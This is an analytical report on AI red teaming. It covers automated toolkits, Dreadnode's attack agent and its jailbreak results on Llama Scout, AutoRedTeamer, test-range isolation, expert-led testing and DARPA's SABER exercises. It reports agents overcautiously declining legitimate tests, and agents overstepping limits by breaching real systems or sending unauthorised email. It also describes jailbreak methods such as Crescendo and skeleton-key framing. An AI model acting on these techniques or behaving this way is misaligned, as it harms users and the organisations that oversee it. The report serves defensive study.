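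Microsoft (2024) explains that Counterfit remained useful for traditional models but did not meet its red team's needs for generative AI, where the principles and possible points of attack were different. For example, a program can immediately check a classifier's answer for a photograph of a truck because the photograph has one correct label, whereas a chatbot's reply has no such label to check against. Microsoft therefore built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, for generative systems.

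The older tools are still useful because a drone's detector is a classifier. *BlackIce* (2025) describes a collection of AI red-teaming tools that includes ART alongside PyRIT and Promptfoo. The tools often need conflicting versions of other software, so BlackIce packages them in a single container, and testers don't have to install each one separately.

### What PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo automate

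The three best-known open toolkits for language models automate different amounts of the work.

| Toolkit | Owner | What it automates | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks over several messages, stacked transforms, scoring and records of conversations | Chooses and combines the parts for anything beyond the ready-made scans |
| garak | NVIDIA | A scan with built-in attacks, each matched to suitable judges | Picks the model and interprets the failure rates |
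| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Generation and grading of attacks from a configuration file, repeated when the application changes | Describes the application and the tests, and decides which failures should delay a release |

PyRIT is the most flexible of the toolkits because its parts are interchangeable. A team can swap one attack for another, for example, and keep the same goals and judge. PyRIT includes the Crescendo attack, which starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. Each new message in such an attack is based on the earlier conversation, so PyRIT's database is used to run the attack as well as to log it. Microsoft (2025) announced in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* that it had also built PyRIT into its Azure AI Foundry service.

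NVIDIA compares garak to nmap, a program that network administrators use to scan computers for openings. By default, garak runs all its attacks against the chosen model and sends each prompt ten times. It reports a failure rate for each attack and lists the successful attempts separately. Even with ten tries, an attack that works one time in twenty would show up in only about 40% of scans. Many of garak's attacks use prepared prompts. One uses a small attacker model that reacts to the target's replies, but NVIDIA describes it as a prototype.

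Promptfoo is for developers who want to test an application every time they change it. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company behind it in 2024. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools. OpenAI gave the same figure when it announced its purchase of the company. It planned to add the technology to Frontier, its platform for building AI agents for businesses. Promptfoo says on its project page that it is now part of OpenAI and that the toolkit remains open source.

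All three are under active development. PyRIT has reached version 1.2.1, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists October releases of garak (0.17.1) and Promptfoo (0.125.1).

Each of the three owners has a commercial interest in AI, and OpenAI now owns a tool that its customers use to test its models. Anyone can read the code and add attacks, so an owner could not easily weaken a test in secret. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if an owner were slow to add an attack that made its own products look bad.

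### An agent that chooses the attacks

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that the number of available techniques has become a problem. Operators have to learn which attacks suit which targets, write code to combine them and start again when the combination fails, so they spend more time building tests than examining the target. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells an alternative, but their criticism is informed, since Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda co-created both Counterfit and PyRIT, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The complaint about writing code applies less to current versions of PyRIT, which have a command-line scanner and a graphical interface.

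In Dreadnode's system, an operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent does the rest:

1. The agent chooses an attack, transforms and a judge, and writes a Python script that combines them.
2. It runs the script against the target and monitors progress.
3. It reads the output and summarises the results.
4. It sends the findings and the full record to Dreadnode's platform, which grades them by severity and produces a report.

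The operator can then ask for a different attack on the same target, or for more attempts where the target partly complied. The agent keeps track of what it has tried during the session. It can also suggest TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar target, Crescendo for one that resists single-message attacks, and Rainbow Teaming when the operator wants to find many kinds of failure.

When Dreadnode published its paper in May 2026, the agent could use more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers (Dreadnode's term for judges). Attacks and transforms can be paired in over 20,000 ways, far more than anyone would try by hand. The catalogue also includes attacks on image classifiers, such as HopSkipJump. The scripts remain available, so an operator can read what the agent did and run it again.

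### The Llama Scout study

Dreadnode demonstrated the agent on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The test's 68 goals covered harmful content and biased output. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), which refines prompts much as TAP does but connects them in a graph. It sent some requests unaltered and changed each of the others with translation, Base64, a role-play scenario or a "skeleton key" framing, which tells the model that its usual restrictions do not apply. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

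The agent ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 attempts, in about three hours without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, but in their more detailed results, 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks, 20 got partial answers and 253 ended in refusals.

The researchers do not define the 85%, but it matches the number of findings that the platform recorded, 573 out of 674. Only 421 of these were jailbreaks or partial answers. The remaining 152 match the number of findings that the platform graded as low severity, so the 85% seems to include 152 refusals, and 59.5% is a better estimate of how often the attacks worked.

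The results for individual attacks are also hard to interpret. The reported success rate is 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP, and no average of those numbers can be as low as 85%. They may be the share of goals that each method achieved at least once. TAP needed an average of 25.4 attempts per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for GAP.

Role-play and skeleton-key framing also had reported success rates of 100%, while Base64 had the lowest at 75%. Requests with no transform succeeded 80% of the time, but the attack algorithms still rewrote them, so this is not the rate at which Llama Scout answered plain requests. Testing every goal with every attack and transform option would have taken 1,020 attacks, and the agent ran about two-thirds of them. If some transforms were tested on easier goals, comparing their success rates would be misleading.

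The study is good evidence that one operator can now run hundreds of varied attacks in an afternoon. Dheekonda and colleagues claim that this reduces weeks of work to hours, but they did not time a human team on the same task. They also acknowledge that the three-hour test used only a small part of the catalogue and that a full assessment takes days.

Help Net Security points out that the agent's success against a mid-size model from 2025 is a poor guide to how it would do against current frontier systems. The study also doesn't show that the agent chooses attacks well, because the researchers did not compare its choices with an expert's. A simpler check would be to compare the agent with a program that picks attacks at random from the same catalogue, with the same number of attempts. If the agent did no better, the catalogue would explain its success. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that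 skilled people still outperform the agent in several areas, including elaborate social engineering and new kinds of target with little history of attacks.

The agent also sometimes refuses to run tests. Its underlying model can mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request, and Dheekonda said well-aligned frontier models decline to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. Help Net Security gives this as the reason for using a Moonshot model as both attacker and judge. Refusals could leave the largest testing gaps in the most dangerous categories, and a report that listed only successful attacks would make those gaps look like good results. The log should therefore record every test the agent declined to run.

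Dreadnode's platform graded 232 of its findings as critical. Help Net Security argues that the scarce skill will be deciding which findings matter in a particular deployment and which are mistakes by the judge. Operators can overrule a verdict, and the platform then recalculates the totals. Dreadnode published examples of the model's harmful replies without first telling Meta about the findings.

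Agent Security Index reports that Dreadnode has since expanded the catalogue to more than 70 attacks and 600 transforms, and that the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026.

### AutoRedTeamer's memory

Dreadnode's agent builds on what it has tried in a session. AutoRedTeamer, a research system that Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), uses statistics on how well its past attacks worked to choose attacks for new goals. For each combination of attacks, it records the success rate, the number of model calls needed and how often it has used the combination. A language model then picks a combination to try based on these statistics and the next test case.

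Recording both the success rate and the number of calls helps because the attack that uses the fewest calls per attempt may need more calls per success. Suppose that one combination takes ten calls and works 60% of the time, while another takes four calls and works 15% of the time. The first needs about 17 calls for each success and the second about 27. An agent that relies on its memory of past results might also not retry a good combination that failed on its first few attempts.

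A second agent keeps the catalogue up to date. It searches a database of academic papers for recent attacks, scores each paper for novelty and reported results, and writes code for the most promising attacks. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. It tests each attack on part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. It adds the attacks that meet this threshold to the catalogue.

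Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with other automated methods on HarmBench. AutoDAN-Turbo, its closest rival, also discovers its own strategies but needs a long preparation phase.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per test case on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 26 |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 762 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 8, plus 60,000 in preparation |
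| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 14, plus 82 in preparation |

The AutoRedTeamer paper reports that its method had a higher success rate at a lower cost on all four models, but its figures show AutoDAN-Turbo ahead on GPT-4o and level on Mixtral. AutoRedTeamer's advantage is clearest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the other three methods almost never worked. It also needs far less preparation. On Llama, AutoDAN-Turbo would become cheaper overall only after about 10,000 test cases.

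The claimed 46% reduction in cost matches the drop in calls on Llama, from 26 for PAIR to 14 for AutoRedTeamer. All four targets came out before 2025, so the success rates are mainly useful for comparing the methods. These results don't show how much AutoRedTeamer's memory contributed, because it differs from the other methods in other ways too.

### Why automated tests need an isolated range

An agent that fails a test may send an email, change a price or erase a file, whereas a chatbot only produces a bad reply that the tester can delete. A pipeline can also make the agent repeat its failure hundreds of times before anyone looks. Testers therefore need an isolated range, which is a copy of the system with invented data and accounts and no connection to real customers or outside networks. In a test of OpenAI's Atlas agent, for example, the agent sent a resignation letter addressed to the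 chief executive, who might have received it if the test had used a real employee's mailbox.

The attacking system needs to be isolated too. Dreadnode's agent writes and runs its own scripts, and AutoRedTeamer writes code based on papers it finds online. Both also read text that their operators did not write, which exposes them to prompt injection. An agent that pursues a goal persistently may also find a route that the tester never meant to allow, so it can complete its assignment "and still cross a security boundary" (NVIDIA, *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*). In 2026, AI agents in developers' security evaluations broke into the systems of real organisations.

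The limits that keep an agent inside the test have to be enforced from outside the agent. Instructions alone are not enough, because one aim of the test is to break them. The tester can block network connections, use passwords that work only inside the test range, cap the agent's spending and running time, and keep the log where neither the attacker nor the target can alter it.

The testing software needs the same care. Agent Security Index warns users not to put the web platform of A.I.G, an open testing tool from Tencent, on the public internet, because it has no login. The logs may also contain dangerous material. Llama Scout's replies included working instructions for serious harm, which anyone with access to the log can read.

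The tester also has to reset the range between attempts. If an attack persuades a vending agent to cut a price to $0.50, the next attack will start with the price already changed, and the judge may count that attack as a success even if it did nothing. The range needs realistic amounts of ordinary material as well as the attack, because an agent with three emails in its inbox may notice a planted message that it would miss among three hundred.

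## The case for expert-led red teaming

Someone has to write the goal of an automated test. The owner of the shop assistant wanted to protect a discount code, so the program searched for messages that would reveal it. The program could run for a month without reporting that the assistant also promises refunds the shop does not offer, because nobody set up the judge to check for that.

Supporters of expert-led testing argue that writing the goal is the hard part, because it requires knowing who uses the system, what they rely on it for and which mistakes they could live with. Suppose a tester spends a day with the forest agency's rangers and learns that they have only one patrol car. The timber thieves could then park an old truck at the far end of the reserve, wait for the drone to report it, and drive their own truck out the other way while the rangers investigate. A search for patterns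 that hide a truck would not find this attack, because the detector correctly reports the parked truck.

### How much the written goal matters

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of the goal affects an automated test. They started with the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. A language model rewrote each exercise's instructions for every combination of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them with PAIR and ran them against five open models.

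Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the model.

The level of detail in the instructions had a small effect overall. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The effect on individual models could be much larger. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the narrower versions. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but no original set of instructions came both with and without examples, so some other difference between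 the exercises may explain the gap.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment only partly supports this, because it measured how often attacks produced harms named in the instructions and did not test whether a program could identify harms the instructions left out.

Programs can propose goals as well. OpenAI's 2024 method had a language model brainstorm them, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* (2026) describes Clarity, a tool in which several AI "thinkers" examine a planned system from angles such as security and human factors. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, said its analysis goes well beyond what a single reviewer would typically catch. He gave no measurements, but a model can plausibly list more possible failures than a tired engineer.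 Engineers then have to decide which of them matter, and a longer list gives them more to assess, so the case for experts is stronger for choosing between goals than for proposing them.

### Microsoft's 100 products

In the fullest account of expert-led testing, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from their own work. The team had carried out 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Only 24% of the products were models. The rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), which are assistants built into other software.

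The team describes each vulnerability by the system it affects, the actor who triggers it, the actor's technique, the weakness the technique exploits, and the impact. Two of the paper's case studies show how much these descriptions can differ.

| Part of the description | Chatbot case | Video case |
|---|---|---|
| System | A chatbot built on a language model | An application that processes video with generative AI |
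| Actor | A user in distress | A malicious user |
| Technique | An ordinary conversation over several messages | Uploading a specially made video file |
| Weakness | Safety training that does not prepare the model for such a user | An outdated software component |
| Impact | Harm to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

In the chatbot case, testers played people who were grieving, wanted mental-health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. These people are not attacking the system, so the exercise falls outside NIST's older definition of red teaming, in which the team emulates an adversary. Judging the chatbot's replies is also very hard to automate. A reply that gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation would pass a simple check, but a grieving person might feel dismissed by it.

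The video application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. A malicious file could make the application's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. Prompting the model would not have exposed this flaw. However, standard security scanners flag outdated components automatically, so the case is better evidence for testing the whole application than for choosing expert testers over automated tools.

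The first lesson in the paper is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. For example, the same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records. An invented detail is harmless in a story, but in a patient's summary it could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. The team starts with a harmful outcome and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because starting with a favourite attack is more likely to produce unimportant findings.

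Kumar and colleagues also advise testers to try simple methods first, because real attackers rarely need to compute gradients. A weakness elsewhere in the application may be easier to exploit than the model. They distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark scores a model on harms its designers anticipated, and a new capability or use may create a harm that no benchmark covers.

### What Microsoft automates

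Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT for high-volume work, such as repeating an attack to estimate how often it succeeds. People decide which risks to pursue and judge the results where automatic scoring is unreliable. Kumar and colleagues consider language models useful for recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less dependable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. They also rely on people to judge harms that depend on language and culture, and to anticipate how a user will feel about a reply.

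The Microsoft study describes the team's own practice and doesn't count what PyRIT would have missed alone. It also dates from January 2025, and more of the work has been automated since. Dheekonda worked on both that study and Dreadnode's agent, which now chooses the attacks and the judges, although the operator still states the goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) claims that people outperform automated methods when defences change or depend on context, but GPT-Red later outperformed human contestants, which counts against any general rule.

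Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, provide some evidence from outside Microsoft. They interviewed 17 practitioners in China, mostly red teamers. Of the 15 red teamers they asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available. Their complaints included poor accuracy and poor fit with their work. The sample is small and the tools have improved since, so the interviews are better evidence of what testers need than of what the tools can do today.

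### Whether automation wears away skill

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, warn that automation meant to stretch scarce expert judgement could make it scarcer. Testers develop judgement by doing the work. If an organisation buys tools only to produce more tests at a lower cost, it may treat its testers' time as an expense to cut and give them less say in how the testing is done. It could then lose the people who can tell when the tools are wrong.

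Their evidence is an analogy with content moderation on social media. Platforms automated moderation to cut costs and handle more posts. Some moderators had to work faster without more support, and many left. Automatic filters also flagged acceptable posts, which gave moderators more to review. Facebook's systems failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

Zhang and colleagues propose three principles for tools that would support testers:

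- Proficiency: tools should build skill. A new tester could train on material that becomes gradually more disturbing, and a program could generate variations of an expert's prompt.
- Agency: testers should keep control over decisions that need their judgement. A program might flag obvious violations and leave the subtle ones to a person, or turn a distressing photograph into a drawing that the tester can still assess.
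- Adaptability: standard tests should leave room for checks designed for one community or setting.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies a concern about operator skill from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to security testing. Bainbridge noted that the people supervising automated systems in her day were former manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. A security tester who has only supervised an agent may be unable to take over when it misreads a target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance.

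Zhang and colleagues do not measure loss of skill among red teamers, and the history of moderation is better evidence about working conditions than about ability. Any effect on skill probably depends on which tasks the tools take over. Few people would miss the configuration work that Dreadnode's agent does for them. Reading hundreds of failed attempts is also tedious, but it may be how a tester learns to recognise a promising one.

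One practitioner whom Ren and colleagues interviewed needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, so he used ChatGPT to turn each good example into many variants. His whole team adopted the method, and he said the red team then began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. In that case, automation gave a small team more influence. A direct test of the skill argument would compare testers who had used agents for a year with testers who had not, by giving both groups an unfamiliar system to test without agents.

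### Failures outside the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has narrowed mostly to looking for bad outputs from a finished model. They trace red teaming to the war games of the Prussian army and describe its later military use as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. They want teams to test both the model and the system around it through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

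Many of the questions they raise involve no attack. At inception, a red team for the forest agency might ask whether a locked gate on the only road out would stop more trucks than a drone would. During design, it might ask whether rangers will stop patrolling places where the map shows nothing. During maintenance, it might check whether the detector, trained on summer photographs, still works in snow. A program that measures attack success would miss all three problems.

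Microsoft's later work with AI agents supports part of this argument. In April 2025 its red team published a list of ways that agents fail, based largely on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises the list after a year of tests on deployed systems. The tests confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures the team had not expected. According to Microsoft, some of these failures appear only over several steps of a complete task, so tests of the model alone will not expose them. The experts were right to look beyond the model, but they needed to test deployed systems to make their list accurate.

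Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it, so they cannot show that a team following it would find more vulnerabilities. They concede that much of the testing now called red teaming could be automated, and that their proposal would be difficult to coordinate. A program can also test more than the model itself, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. The narrowness that Majumdar and colleagues describe therefore comes partly from what people choose to connect their tools to.

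A broader remit also requires authority that many red teams lack. Eleven of the practitioners in Ren and colleagues' study said that red teaming began after the software was built, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, a flawed design is hard to change. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win.

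### Few experts and slow engagements

The strongest objection to relying on experts is that there are too few of them and they work slowly. Even Microsoft, one of the largest software companies in the world, took about four years to complete 80 operations, or about 20 a year. If an engagement takes three weeks and the developers change the product every week, the final report describes an outdated version.

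Even a large team lacks much of the knowledge it needs. In July 2026 Microsoft said that no single internal team could fully replicate the expertise in specialist fields, languages and regions needed to find many high-risk failures. It launched an External Red Team Alliance, which gives unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Microsoft's decision to fund outside experts also shows how hard it is to hire people with this expertise.

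Many red teams are also far less expert than the argument assumes. More than half of the participants in Ren and colleagues' study had less than a year of experience. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. An outside specialist on a government project was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them, a task a program could do more cheaply. Experience has drawbacks too. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the training and become less creative.

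Expert findings are hard to reproduce because much of the tester's method is unwritten. Written instructions would help, but Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some teams published their instructions in full, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports did not describe them at all. When two teams report different results for the same product, a reader often cannot tell whether the product changed or the teams looked for different things.

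Software can preserve some of what an expert finds. Microsoft's RAMPART lets developers turn an attack into a test that runs every time they change the code. They can run each test many times and set the share of runs that must pass. Kumar told Help Net Security that Microsoft's incident team generated 100 variants of one reported vulnerability and used them to check its fixes. He said this took hours instead of weeks, but did not describe a timed comparison.

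Such tests are based on an expert's past decision about what matters, and that decision can go out of date. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, the test for the discount code will still pass. Someone has to notice that a customer would now rather get a refund from the assistant than a discount code.

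## The case for testing whole systems in the field

A tester can find a serious weakness in a model without showing that an attacker could use it. For example, a tester with a copy of a forest agency's truck detector could design a tarpaulin that hides trucks from it, but timber thieves would have to guess which detector the agency bought.

Supporters of field testing want red teams to face the same difficulties as a real attacker and to measure how attacks affect the mission. DARPA argues for this in detail in the documents behind its SABER programme. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the links between them.

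### What laboratory tests assume

In most earlier research, the attacker had direct control over the model's inputs and full white-box access, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's call for bids. Researchers seldom addressed how an enemy would get a copy of the model or how an altered input would reach it.

They also tended to test one fixed input at a time. In the field, the light and weather change, the camera and its target both move, and each sensor processes what it records before the model receives it. A pattern that works on a screen may also lose its effect when someone prints it.

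DARPA concludes that laboratory results give "a large upper bound" on how well the attacks work, and that nobody knows whether they come near it in practice. The gap could be large. In an invented example, a pattern fools a detector in 90% of laboratory trials, an enemy has a 40% chance of getting a good enough copy of the detector to design the pattern, and the printed pattern still works despite weather, distance and viewing angle half the time. An attack that needs all three would work in only 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18% of cases.

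However, the bound applies only to the attack tested in the laboratory. An enemy who cannot copy the detector might jam the drone's navigation or tamper with its training data, and an experiment with printed patterns does not bound the harm from either. When DARPA announced the programme, Bastian said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks. Laboratory tests can therefore understate the danger to the mission even when they overstate the danger of a single attack.

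Field conditions can also make the defender's job harder. DARPA notes that an AI system may perform worse in the field than in the laboratory, even without an attack. If a detector already performs poorly at dusk, a slightly misleading pattern may be enough to make it miss a truck. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) identifies both the operational environment and deliberate attacks as sources of risk.

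The US military had rules for operational tests of AI before it had good ways to attack the AI during those tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Three months later, DARPA wrote that there was still no well-developed way to assess whether fielded military AI could withstand attacks on the AI itself. The department had an established process for testing ordinary cybersecurity, in which testers first work with a system's developers to look for flaws and later attack it as an enemy would.

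### Where the red team can attack

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for bidders (Bastian, 2025), gives the example of a drone with several sensors and a model that recognises objects. An attacker can interfere at many points in the pipeline that builds and runs the model.

| Part of the pipeline | What it does | How an attacker might interfere |
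|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Supply the scenes that the sensors record | Alter a scene to mislead the finished model or spoil future training data |
| Sensors | Record images, heat and other signals | Disturb the sensors or corrupt the data they send |
| Data store | Collects and sorts recordings for training | Break in and change the recordings |
| Model development | Trains, evaluates and packages the model | Change the model itself |
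| Delivery software | Sends new versions of the model to the drone | Interfere with the delivery |
| Software that runs the model | Applies the model to live sensor data | Degrade the incoming data, or probe the model for information |

SABER groups its techniques under the acronym PACE. Physical techniques change objects or scenes, adversarial AI techniques use inputs designed to mislead a model, cyber techniques break into computers and networks, and electronic warfare uses radio waves, light or other emissions to disturb sensors. The red team can combine them. For example, one member might break into a network and steal a copy of a model, which another then uses to design a misleading pattern. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain".

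Even a field test could miss tampering with training data. DARPA gives the example of a model that an attacker has trained to fail in one environment but perform well on test ranges. SABER's exercises therefore include a working pipeline for retraining the model.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team may attack only through the AI. It may alter what a vehicle's model receives so that the model steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly or launch cyberattacks on the other side's command centres.

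These limits make it easier to tell whether the AI caused a mission to fail. But they also leave out part of what a commander needs to know, because a hijacked vehicle is lost whether or not the attacker fooled its model. If taking over the steering were easier than misleading the cameras, SABER's scores would not show it.

Under the solicitation, the red team gets no advance access, such as passwords, pre-installed backdoors or copies of the model, and has to gain whatever access an attack requires. DARPA was less strict in its later answers to bidders, saying it will experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The last apparently means that the attacker cannot even query the model. The team will also receive general information about each system and may get a substitute to practise on.

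Testing attacks at several levels of access could be more useful than always using the lowest. If white-box attacks did far more damage than hidden-box ones, that would directly support DARPA's objection to laboratory research. If the damage were similar, access would matter less than DARPA assumes, and cheaper white-box tests would better predict results in the field.

SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by deciding whether a shape is a truck, and not generative models such as chatbots. DARPA expects discriminative models to be widespread in near-term military systems, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were concentrating on generative AI and neglecting older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield.

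### Two exercises with vehicles and drones

SABER has two exercises, each lasting nine months. The red team attacks in four experiments of about a week, held in months one, three, six and nine. It uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' new tools in the others.

| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | A vehicle that drives itself across country to a goal | A rotary-wing drone that flies missions such as reconnaissance or a strike |
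| Likely sensors | Cameras, heat sensors, GPS, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar | Cameras and possibly heat sensors |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

Existing teams supply the vehicles and drones, contractors build the attack tools, and a government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. One bidder assumed the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road autonomous driving, and DARPA did not correct the assumption in its reply. DARPA has since finished RACER's eighth and last experiment, at the Fort Irwin National Training Center in California.

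The plans include several things that a test of the model alone would miss. The red team has to deal with several sensors at once. DARPA also plans to measure how attacks affect the system's human supervisor, and to vary how easy the attacks are to notice.

Average speed is only a rough measure of how well a vehicle performs its mission. Suppose a vehicle has to carry supplies ten kilometres within an hour and normally drives at 20 km/h, so the trip takes 30 minutes. If an attack cuts its speed to 12 km/h, the trip takes 50 minutes and the supplies still arrive on time. At 8.6 km/h, it takes about 70 minutes and the mission fails. A small difference in speed can matter a great deal when the vehicle is close to missing its deadline, and very little otherwise. Bastian mentions both resupply and casualty evacuation as uses for such vehicles, and a 20-minute delay might be harmless when delivering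 supplies but fatal to a casualty.

The drone exercise comes closer to measuring a mission effect, because the drone either completes its task or does not. But this measure needs many flights. If a drone completed 18 of 20 missions without an attack and 14 of 20 with one, its success rate would fall from 90% to 70%. With so few missions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a slight improvement to a drop of 44 points. A week is not long for repeating flights across several kinds of attack, levels of access and weather conditions. Testers who need thousands of attempts have to simulate most of them.

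The comparison between experiments has another weakness. The red team learns about its target as it goes, and Bastian plans to make the ground vehicle's surroundings more difficult over time. If the attacks do more damage in month nine than in month one, better tools may be only part of the reason. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess systems more effectively than one without them. Testing this directly would require another team that spent the same nine months with only the old tools, and DARPA's published plan does not include one.

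### The red team's score

DARPA scores the exercises with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1/(θP·*P* + θT·*T* + θC·*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 16 km/h under attack, *P* is 0.8. *T* is the time and *C* the cost, including computing power, of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights θP, θT and θC sum to one, and DARPA can change them between exercises.

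A more damaging, quicker or cheaper attack makes the denominator smaller and so raises the score. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. If *P* is 0.8, *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.4, the denominator is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65, and ARTE is 1.54.

DARPA wants the score to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% over the baseline. With the invented values, the red team could meet each target by doing more damage or by making the same attack faster and cheaper.

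| Experiment | Target for ARTE | *P* needed if time and cost do not change | *T* + *C* needed if *P* stays at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 (baseline) | 1.54 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Month 3 | 1.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Month 6 | 1.85 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Month 9 | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

In the third column, the attack eventually cuts the vehicle's speed by 57%. In the last column, the speed loss stays at its original 20%. A 40% increase in ARTE may therefore mean that the attack needs fewer resources and less time but does no more harm to the mission. That is still worth knowing, because an enemy can use such an attack more often.

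With these weights, the formula would even reward a red team for doing nothing. Without an attack, *P* is 1 and both *T* and *C* are 0, so ARTE is 1/0.5 = 2. This beats the baseline and the month-six target. An attack scores higher than inaction only when

θP × (1 − *P*) > θT·*T* + θC·*C*.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.25. Raising the weight on performance to 0.8 and lowering the others to 0.1 would fix the problem, because the baseline attack would then score 1.35 and inaction 1.25. DARPA could also count only attacks that do a minimum amount of damage. The solicitation leaves the weights open, and DARPA plans to decide how to scale time and cost after the baseline experiments.

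DARPA says the metric is meant to bring out a range of workable attacks instead of a single best one, and Bastian plots *P*, *T* and *C* on separate axes. A commander would learn more from those three numbers than from ARTE, which measures the red team, not the vehicle. A high score might mean the vehicle is easy to attack or the team is very good. The score also leaves out the chance that an enemy would try the attack, which a commander would need to judge the risk to a mission.

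Bastian's slides use *R* for ARTE and call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk. This seems backwards, because *R* rises and 1/*R* falls when attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. In the example, 1/*R* drops from 0.65 to 0.46 as the red team reaches its final target, even though the danger has grown. 1/*R* makes more sense as a rough measure of how well the system withstands the red team.

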